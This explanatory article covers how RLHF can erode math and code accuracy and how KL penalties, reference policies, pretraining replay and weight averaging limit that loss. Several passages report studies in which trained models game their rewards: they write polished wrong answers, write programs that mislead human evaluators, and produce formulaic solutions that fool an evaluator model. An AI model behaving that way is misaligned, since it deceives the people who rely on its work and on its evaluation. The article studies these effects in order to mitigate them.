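# How KL penalties, reference models, pretraining data and weight averaging protect math and code accuracy during RLHF

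## What can RLHF do to math and code accuracy, and what protections exist?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. This process can also weaken skills the language model already had. The model may become more pleasant to talk to but worse at arithmetic, or at writing programs that run. This loss of skill is usually called the alignment tax. Developers limit it in four main ways. They penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, choose that copy carefully, keep some of the original training text in the training data, or average the finished weights with earlier ones.

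### From pretraining to PPO

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The model gains much of its skill in math and code at this stage. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to reproduce them. The result is called the SFT model. From here on, we treat the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over the possible answers y to a prompt x.

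The third stage produces the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Their contractors, about 40 people, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r(x, y). For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training loss is

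−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. A gap of one point amounts to a prediction that a person would pick the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of zero is a coin toss. Correctness enters this loss only through the people who did the choosing. If they rewarded a confident tone, so will the model. A reward model built in this way from general conversation is a chat reward model, and its score is a proxy reward: it stands in for the quality that the developers really want.

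The last stage is reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and a value model estimates the expected score. Training makes tokens more probable if they led to a better score than expected and less probable if they led to a worse one. PPO also clips its updates: once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) lists four models that must work together: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

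The clip and the reference policy both restrain how far the policy moves. The clip compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still take it far from where it started. A penalty on distance from the reference policy restrains this total change because the reference stays fixed throughout training.

### KL divergence

The distance in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt x,

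KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over all possible answers, with each answer weighted by how often the policy gives it. It is measured in nats. Zero means that the two distributions are identical, and one nat means that the policy's answers are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

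Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.31. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners talk about it as one, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF normally uses the first direction, which heavily penalizes answers that the policy gives often and the reference policy would almost never give.

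Summing over every possible answer to a real prompt is infeasible, so the training code samples an answer from the policy instead. It adds up the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each assign to the answer's tokens, then subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's. The average of this difference over many samples estimates the divergence. PPO then maximises the proxy reward minus β times the divergence, where β, the KL coefficient, sets how heavily drift from the reference model is penalised.

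### DPO: preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of most of this apparatus. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, reward minus β times the divergence. Its best possible policy has a known formula, and they solve that formula backwards for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer turns out to be β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The policy thus defines a reward model of its own, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to it directly:

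−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The prompt-only term cancels because both answers share a prompt. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs no sampling during training and no value model. It still uses a reference policy and β, so, as with PPO, developers must choose which reference to use and how tightly to hold the policy to it. A bias in the preference pairs reaches the policy under both methods, through the reward model in PPO and directly in DPO.

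### How a polished wrong solution can win

In one problem from a standard set of school exercises, Beth bakes four two-dozen batches of cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. One answer reads "8 dozen is 96, and 96/16 = 6", which is right. Another restates the problem and sets out numbered steps under bold headings, but misreads the batches as one dozen each and gets 48 cookies, or three per person. It ends by checking that 16 × 3 = 48, which is correct arithmetic but uses the wrong total. A chat reward model does not solve the problem independently, so it has to score both answers on features associated with chosen answers in its training data.

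*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. In an invented example where α is 0.4 and s measures polish, a terse right answer with q = 1 and s = 0.2 scores 0.52, but a polished wrong answer with q = 0 and s = 1 scores higher, at 0.60.

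A polished right answer would score 1.0, higher than both, so this reward does not penalize correctness itself. Whether it does harm depends on what the policy samples. If the policy's polished attempts at a hard problem are mostly wrong and its right ones mostly terse, PPO raises the probability of the wrong ones, but the same reward does no damage if polish and correctness occur together. A reward model can therefore look accurate on its training distribution and still mislead the policy. The appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* constructs a two-point case in which this happens.

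Tests have found that reward models can favour elaborate answers over correct ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Unit tests and known results determined which code and math answers were correct. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a state-of-the-art reward model of the time picked the right answer 46.6% of the time on average across chat, safety, math and code, below the 50% expected from guessing. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on a public preference set and measured 42.4% on the same hard comparisons before applying their correction. They trace the bias to the data, citing earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen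 in 56–63% of pairs, a mild imbalance that training amplifies. Better labels may not be enough to fix the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model can generalise badly even from correctly labelled examples.

When a program can check the answer, the reward can protect accuracy more directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a hand-written reward that added separate scores for format and correctness, so a model could earn the format points while getting the problem wrong. The guide recommends multiplying the two scores instead, so that good format earns nothing when the answer is wrong. This requires a reward that checks correctness by matching a known result or running unit tests, which a chat reward model does not do.

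### Two causes of lost accuracy

RLHF can reduce accuracy if the reward favours wrong answers, because the policy learns to produce them. Lambert says a typical symptom of excessive training is mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

The other cause is forgetting, which can happen even when the reward has no flaws. A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so updates that improve its conversation also alter the weights its algebra depends on. If no training prompt involves algebra, the reward does not reflect the damage, and training does not correct it. InstructGPT's data shows how these conditions arise. In Ouyang and colleagues' breakdown of their prompts, open-ended generation makes up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, while mathematics and code have no category of their own. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on training a Chinese chat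 model, describes a small case of forgetting. After RLHF, the model sometimes misidentified itself and produced invalid JSON, a structured data format, which the report attributes to the difference between the SFT data and the RLHF data.

Flawed rewards and forgetting need different remedies. A better reward model won't preserve a skill that no prompt exercises, while a model that rehearses old text can still be rewarded for wrong solutions. When the reward is at fault, the proxy reward on math prompts rises as accuracy on them falls. Forgetting can occur without any math prompts in the training set. Real runs may well have both problems, and the two can share a source. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that a large difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers inflates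 DPO's updates without adding information about quality. The length gaps that teach a reward model to favour long answers can therefore also push the weights further than necessary.

The phrase "alignment tax" covers both causes, but its meaning varies slightly between papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), it is a general worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, which the paper tests on Python exercises using a prompt rather than RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues use it for losses relative to the pretrained GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense and translation tests. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues measure losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, which excludes any loss caused by SFT. Kim and colleagues define it as the average score across a set of general benchmarks before preference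 training minus the average after it. This average can stay level while math falls if another score rises, so the separate scores matter more.

### The benchmarks

Four test sets recur in work on math and code accuracy.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps; Beth's cookies are one of them.
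- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.
- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.

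The math test sets compare the final answer with a known one, and the code test sets run the program. Neither check is perfect. A solution can reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and a policy that has learned to end its responses more conversationally may lose marks because its answer is no longer where the grader looks for it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each one counts for 0.6 percentage points, and the sampling error at 50% accuracy is about four points. A two-point drop on HumanEval alone is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. GSM8K, with about 1,000 test problems, has a sampling error of about 1.6 points at the same accuracy.

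### The four protections

Ouyang and colleagues originally added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, not to preserve mathematical accuracy. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. To reduce the alignment tax itself, they tried PPO-ptx, a variant that mixes pretraining text into the updates. The two methods match the two causes fairly well. The penalty compares outputs on the training prompts, so if those prompts contain no mathematics, it protects mathematics only indirectly, if at all.

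| Protection | What it holds fixed | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The policy's outputs on the training prompts, near those of the reference policy | A frozen reference policy and a value for β | Memory and an extra pass through the reference for each answer; some proxy reward |
| Choice of reference policy | The same outputs, near those of whichever model the developers pick | A checkpoint that still has the skills worth keeping | Little extra computation; a weak reference ties the policy to its own errors |
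| Pretraining text in the mix | The likelihood of old text | The original corpus or a substitute, and a weight γ | Extra training computation at every step; another setting to tune |
| Weight averaging | The weights, near their values before RLHF | Saved models from before and after RLHF | Almost no training; evaluation of several mixing ratios; some proxy reward |

The choice between them often depends on what developers have access to. Many start from a model whose pretraining corpus is not public, as Lin and colleagues point out, so they cannot replay it. One substitute is to replay data from a later stage of training. *ChatGLM-RLHF* adds a next-token loss on a small set of human-annotated answers and keeps the KL penalty. Weight averaging needs only the parameters from before RLHF, θ₀, and those from after it, θ. The averaged model has parameters (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where α is a mixing ratio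 between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the cookie example). Developers can apply weight averaging to a finished model, whatever protections they used during training.

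## How does accuracy change as the reward score rises?

The proxy reward nearly always rises during RLHF, because training maximises it. Accuracy is less predictable. In published runs it has risen alongside the reward, fallen from the start, or risen for a while and then fallen. The best-known account of the rise and fall comes from an experiment that used a larger reward model to measure quality and did not measure accuracy.

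### Gold and proxy rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy so hard that the quality it stands for gets worse. Having people judge answers at every stage of many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, usually without a KL penalty. The gold model also scored the policy's answers, but those scores were not used to train the policy.

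The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured progress by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast early training pays off, and b sets how fast the proxy's flaws eat into the gain. The slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). That is the peak.

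If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL from the starting policy (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

The first 4 nats bring four-fifths of the available gain. The top of the curve is flat, so stopping at 10 or 40 nats instead of 20 costs less than a tenth of it. After that the losses mount, and by 148 nats the policy is back where it started, at least in the gold model's view. (The formula fails very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.)

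Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a barely changed. Because b appears in an exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. In the example, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a better score and gained less, but it did not overoptimise sooner, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

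Noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. When the noise varies as much as the gold score, each point of proxy gain brings only half a point of gold gain, but that gain is still positive. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change, and Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly when the policy's answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

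An answer can have a higher gold score and still be wrong. One of the paper's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answers came from best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With 10 answers, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The selected answer went from right to wrong, while both its proxy score and its gold score ended higher. This is only one question, and the smooth curves average over many, but it is a good reason not to use the gold curve to predict accuracy on GSM8K.

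### Whether a KL penalty improves the curve

Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalty sizes and found no measurable difference in gold score between penalised and unpenalised runs at the same KL distance. The penalty made a run settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping an unpenalised run early, but there was no sign that it guided the policy towards better answers. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

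They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, even without a KL penalty. Clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not say why. The experiment also doesn't measure forgetting, because the gold model scored answers only to the kind of prompts the policy trained on.

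The curve has held up fairly well elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. DPO's win rate therefore peaks too, and correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer law from information theory and tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law accounts for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

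Developers can also delay the peak by collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model partway through. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if a and b stay the same, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. At the peak distance in the example, two rounds would add 1.24 and three would add 1.97, so each extra round adds less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulation with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

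### Reading, translation and common sense

Lin and colleagues measured OpenLLaMA-3B's benchmark performance as its reward rose during rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. Reading comprehension and French-to-English translation scores fell as the reward increased. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

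Only the common-sense scores rise and then fall, as the gold curve does. The steady fall in reading and translation looks more like forgetting, which is how Lin and colleagues interpret the alignment tax in general. The early rise in common sense is harder to explain, but perhaps the model first became better at answering questions as asked, and later losses outweighed that gain. None of the tests covered code, and the nearest to math was DROP, a reading test in which many questions require counting or simple arithmetic based on a passage.

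DROP scores also fell in a long InstructGPT run. Ouyang and colleagues normally trained for 256,000 episodes, each a single sampled answer with its score, but they extended the run to 512,000 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds. Even with PPO-ptx, the policy began above the original GPT-3 and ended slightly below it on DROP and on SQuAD v2, another reading test. The losses were small and would not have shown up in a comparison made only at the start.

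### When coding improves

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more positive conclusion about code in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They applied ordinary RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to models already fine-tuned on Python. The preference data and prompts contained no significant amount of code, so this was a fairly direct test of whether chat training weakens an unrelated skill.

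On HumanEval, RLHF lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the larger ones. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, scored higher than it had before RLHF, whether it was allowed one attempt per problem or as many as 100. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions in general, and they expect large models to forget less when they learn something new.

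The gain was modest. Adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, and when the prompt contained buggy code, the RLHF model did no better than the original. The comparison omits the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. The scores come from finished models, so they do not show whether coding accuracy peaked earlier in training.

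More recent work has found gains from RLHF too. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an RLHF stage raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, at every level of difficulty, and made the model's reasoning shorter. The model already had a great deal of skill to lose before that stage, having trained on more than four million sampled solutions to math problems and nearly three million to coding problems.

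The reward in Bai and colleagues' runs rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of KL. They explain that for small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL grows with the square of the change. Because the straight line doesn't show where quality will start to fall, they also split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's mistakes. Crowdworkers' preferences also didn't match the reward models' predictions.

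### Approval without correctness

People can overlook the same errors that a reward fails to penalize. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. The model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for a problem, not from a chat reward model. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few easy tests of their own.

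Experienced programmers then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after RLHF, but the share of programs that passed every test hardly changed. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The new programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read, and evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's wrong answer to the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

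Wen and colleagues did use a chat reward model in another experiment, on questions about long passages. They trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Approval rose by 9.4 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. To check their method, they also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies did become more accurate, so the problem was the reward rather than PPO.

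In these experiments, human approval rose while accuracy stayed about level, which is better evidence that the training was wasted than that it reduced skill. But the results also give reason to doubt that human ratings can protect accuracy in math and code, where checking an answer takes longer than reading it.

### Recent runs

Few papers plot math or code accuracy directly against a chat reward model's score. The clearest curves from 2025 and 2026 use other imperfect rewards, and accuracy can end much worse in them than in the older curves.

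*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies using process reward models, which score the steps of a math solution. It used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value model. In the run with Skywork-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. Accuracy had little room to fall, so this run mainly shows that a reward can rise without any mathematical progress. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics cut the mean reward from 0.641 to 0.472, so some of the score had come from style.

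*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a closer match to the gold curve, using a reward that came from a language model answering questions about each solution. Reasoning accuracy improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write formulaic solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong results. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

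Accuracy has also fallen as reward rose in other skills. *What Broke & Why* describes a question-answering agent whose hand-written reward favoured searching and good formatting. By step 1,000, its training score had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, which suggested that the reward was the cause. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 had dropped by 43 points. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. Training code often averages KL over tokens, so this figure may not be comparable with the 20 nats in the earlier example, but it suggests that a small KL does not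 guarantee that accuracy is preserved.

### Choosing where to stop

When accuracy rises and then falls, the simplest response is to stop training early. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and keep one from before accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues tested this with checkpoints from iterations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a ten-iteration run. Stopping earlier reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward.

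The proxy reward cannot be used to choose the best checkpoint. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it kept rising after the gold score had peaked, and nothing in its curve marked the peak. The checkpoint with the highest proxy score was therefore already past its best. A fixed KL limit is not much better, because the KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the reward model's quality and the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling reaches its peak at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning does.

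Scoring the policy on new prompts helps only a little. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a chat reward model and kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts. This catches a policy that has overfitted to its training prompts. But the same reward model does the scoring, so if it overrates polished wrong answers in training, it will overrate them here too. A second reward model, as in Bai and colleagues' test, catches some of these errors, but not those that both models share because they were trained on the same kind of data. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final InstructGPT models by human ratings, but Wen and colleagues' results make this method less reassuring for code.

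For math and code, a better test is to give every checkpoint held-out problems with known answers or unit tests. This is easy when the training reward already comes from checking answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) rewards a correct final answer with +1 and any other with −1, and keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a validation set of math problems. The average reward is twice the accuracy minus one, so the two cannot diverge on the same answers. A developer using a chat reward model can run the same validation test, even if the training includes no math problems.

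Developers can't choose a checkpoint by accuracy alone either, since the point of RLHF was to improve the chat model. Lambert notes that too much RLHF can leave a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat and math together, they chose the checkpoint with the best average of chat reward and math correctness. That is reasonable when both are training goals, but a large gain in one can hide a loss in the other, and the balance depends on the scale of the chat reward. For protecting existing skills, it is safer to first reject any checkpoint that has lost more than, say, one point on math or code relative to the SFT model, and then choose the best chat model among the rest.

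A limit that tight requires a validation set much larger than HumanEval, where sampling error alone is about four points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors on HumanEval were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about six points better than it was. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same problems, so the real bias is smaller, but the final score should still come from problems that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

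Stopping early also doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* points out, so the collapse could return with further training. Nor can it preserve a skill that declines from the start. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the best checkpoint for reading and translation was the model before RLHF.

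## What does the KL penalty do to a correct answer?

A KL penalty limits the policy's drift during training, whereas early stopping limits it by ending the run. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference policy. Whether this protects a correct answer depends on how the reward model scores it relative to wrong answers.

### The policy that training aims for

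For a single prompt x, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The aim is to turn both terms into one KL divergence. Dividing by −β makes this a quantity to minimise:

−J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm:

−J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

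This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets formed a probability distribution. They don't, because over all answers they add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing them by Z(x) fixes that and defines a new policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

−J(π)/β = KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match, so the best possible policy is π* itself. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls π* the reward-tilted reference. It gives each answer its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

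Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the same formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely that answer was under the reference policy. They point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. On a math problem, collapsing onto one correct solution does not reduce accuracy, but it removes the variety that makes voting over several sampled solutions useful. With a chat reward model, the highest-scoring answer may be wrong.

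The formula also implies that answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, and that an answer the reference policy never gives keeps zero probability. Real runs may stop well short of π*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) estimated the reward at π* for a small model rewarded for positive sentiment, by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the trained policy's reward was still clearly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

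### A correct answer against a polished wrong one

Suppose the reference policy answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and gives a polished wrong answer the other 40%. The reward model scores every correct answer 1.0 and every polished wrong one 1.5. Under π*, the accuracy is

0.6 · exp(1.0/β) / [ 0.6 · exp(1.0/β) + 0.4 · exp(1.5/β) ]

At β = 1, the correct answers have a weight of 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 and the wrong ones 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79, so accuracy is 1.63/3.42, or 48%. The last column of the table swaps the two scores, so correct answers get 1.5 and wrong ones get 1.0.

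| β | Accuracy when wrong answers score higher | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Accuracy with the scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 0.001 | 62% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.03 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.12 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.86 | over 99% |

(The KL column belongs to the original scores.)

When wrong answers score higher than correct ones, no value of β raises accuracy above the original 60%, and a large β only keeps the loss small. When correct answers score higher, accuracy rises, and a smaller β allows a larger gain. The reward determines whether accuracy rises or falls and β determines by how much, so a developer who strengthens the penalty to limit losses on some problems also gives up gains on others. A benchmark average can hide both effects. If a test set contained equal numbers of each kind of problem, accuracy at β = 0.5 would fall by 24 points on one half and rise by 20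 on the other, but the average would be 58%, close to the original 60%.

Training subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled answer. At β = 0.5, once correct answers have fallen from 60% to 36% of samples, their logarithm is −0.52, so the penalty adds 0.26 to their reward of 1. Wrong answers lose 0.24 from their reward of 1.5. Both now total 1.26, so training stops shifting probability from one to the other. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, so correct answers get the bonus only after they have become rarer.

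The result also depends on how often the reference policy was right. If it had been right 99% of the time, accuracy would fall only to 97% at β = 0.5, but to 40% at β = 0.1. A moderate penalty therefore protects accuracy on problems the SFT model almost always solves, but does much less for problems it solves slightly more than half the time.

The reward and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward and β gives the same policy. A β of 0.1 may therefore be strict in one project and loose in another whose rewards are ten times as large. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before training, which makes their β easier to interpret.

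### How little KL a wrong answer costs

In the 60% example, shifting probability from correct to wrong answers can raise the KL divergence to at most ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which it reaches when every answer is wrong. Real runs have allowed much more. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations only 24 tokens long. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trained models to combine several writing styles, discarded runs that ended above 20 nats because larger values tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. Neither project measured math or code accuracy, but even the 6-nat target is more than six times the divergence needed to get every answer in the example wrong.

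Best-of-n sampling has a KL of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues put at about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. For two samples, the KL is at most 0.19 nats, but accuracy in the example still falls from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), because the higher-scoring sample is correct only if both are.

A 6-nat run could badly damage a model's arithmetic, but it won't necessarily, because much of the KL in a chat run comes from changes in tone, length and formatting. The way developers measure KL can make the damage hard to spot. If math problems make up a tenth of the prompts, a complete switch to wrong answers on them, at 0.92 nats per problem, adds only 0.09 nats to the average. Training code that averages over tokens would show an even smaller number, since 0.92 nats over a 300-token solution is 0.003 per token. That is below the 0.007 logged for the legal model in *Better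 Call Reward* after its accuracy had fallen.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in accuracy on a set of prompts to at most the square root of half the average KL on those prompts. At 0.12 nats the limit is about 25 points, so the example's 24-point loss is close to the worst case. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, the KL on math prompts would have to stay below 0.0002 nats, which is 30,000 times smaller than a 6-nat budget and hardly enough for useful chat training.

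The maximum gain in true reward also grows with the square root of the KL budget. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that a budget of K nats can raise the true reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of true rewards among the reference policy's answers. The amount of preference data also limits the useful budget, so they recommend one that grows in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data then supports about 2.3 more nats. This helps in deciding how far to optimise against a reward model, but p is hard to know, and a budget that suits their gold model's score could still be much too loose to protect accuracy on algebra.

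### What the penalty does not measure

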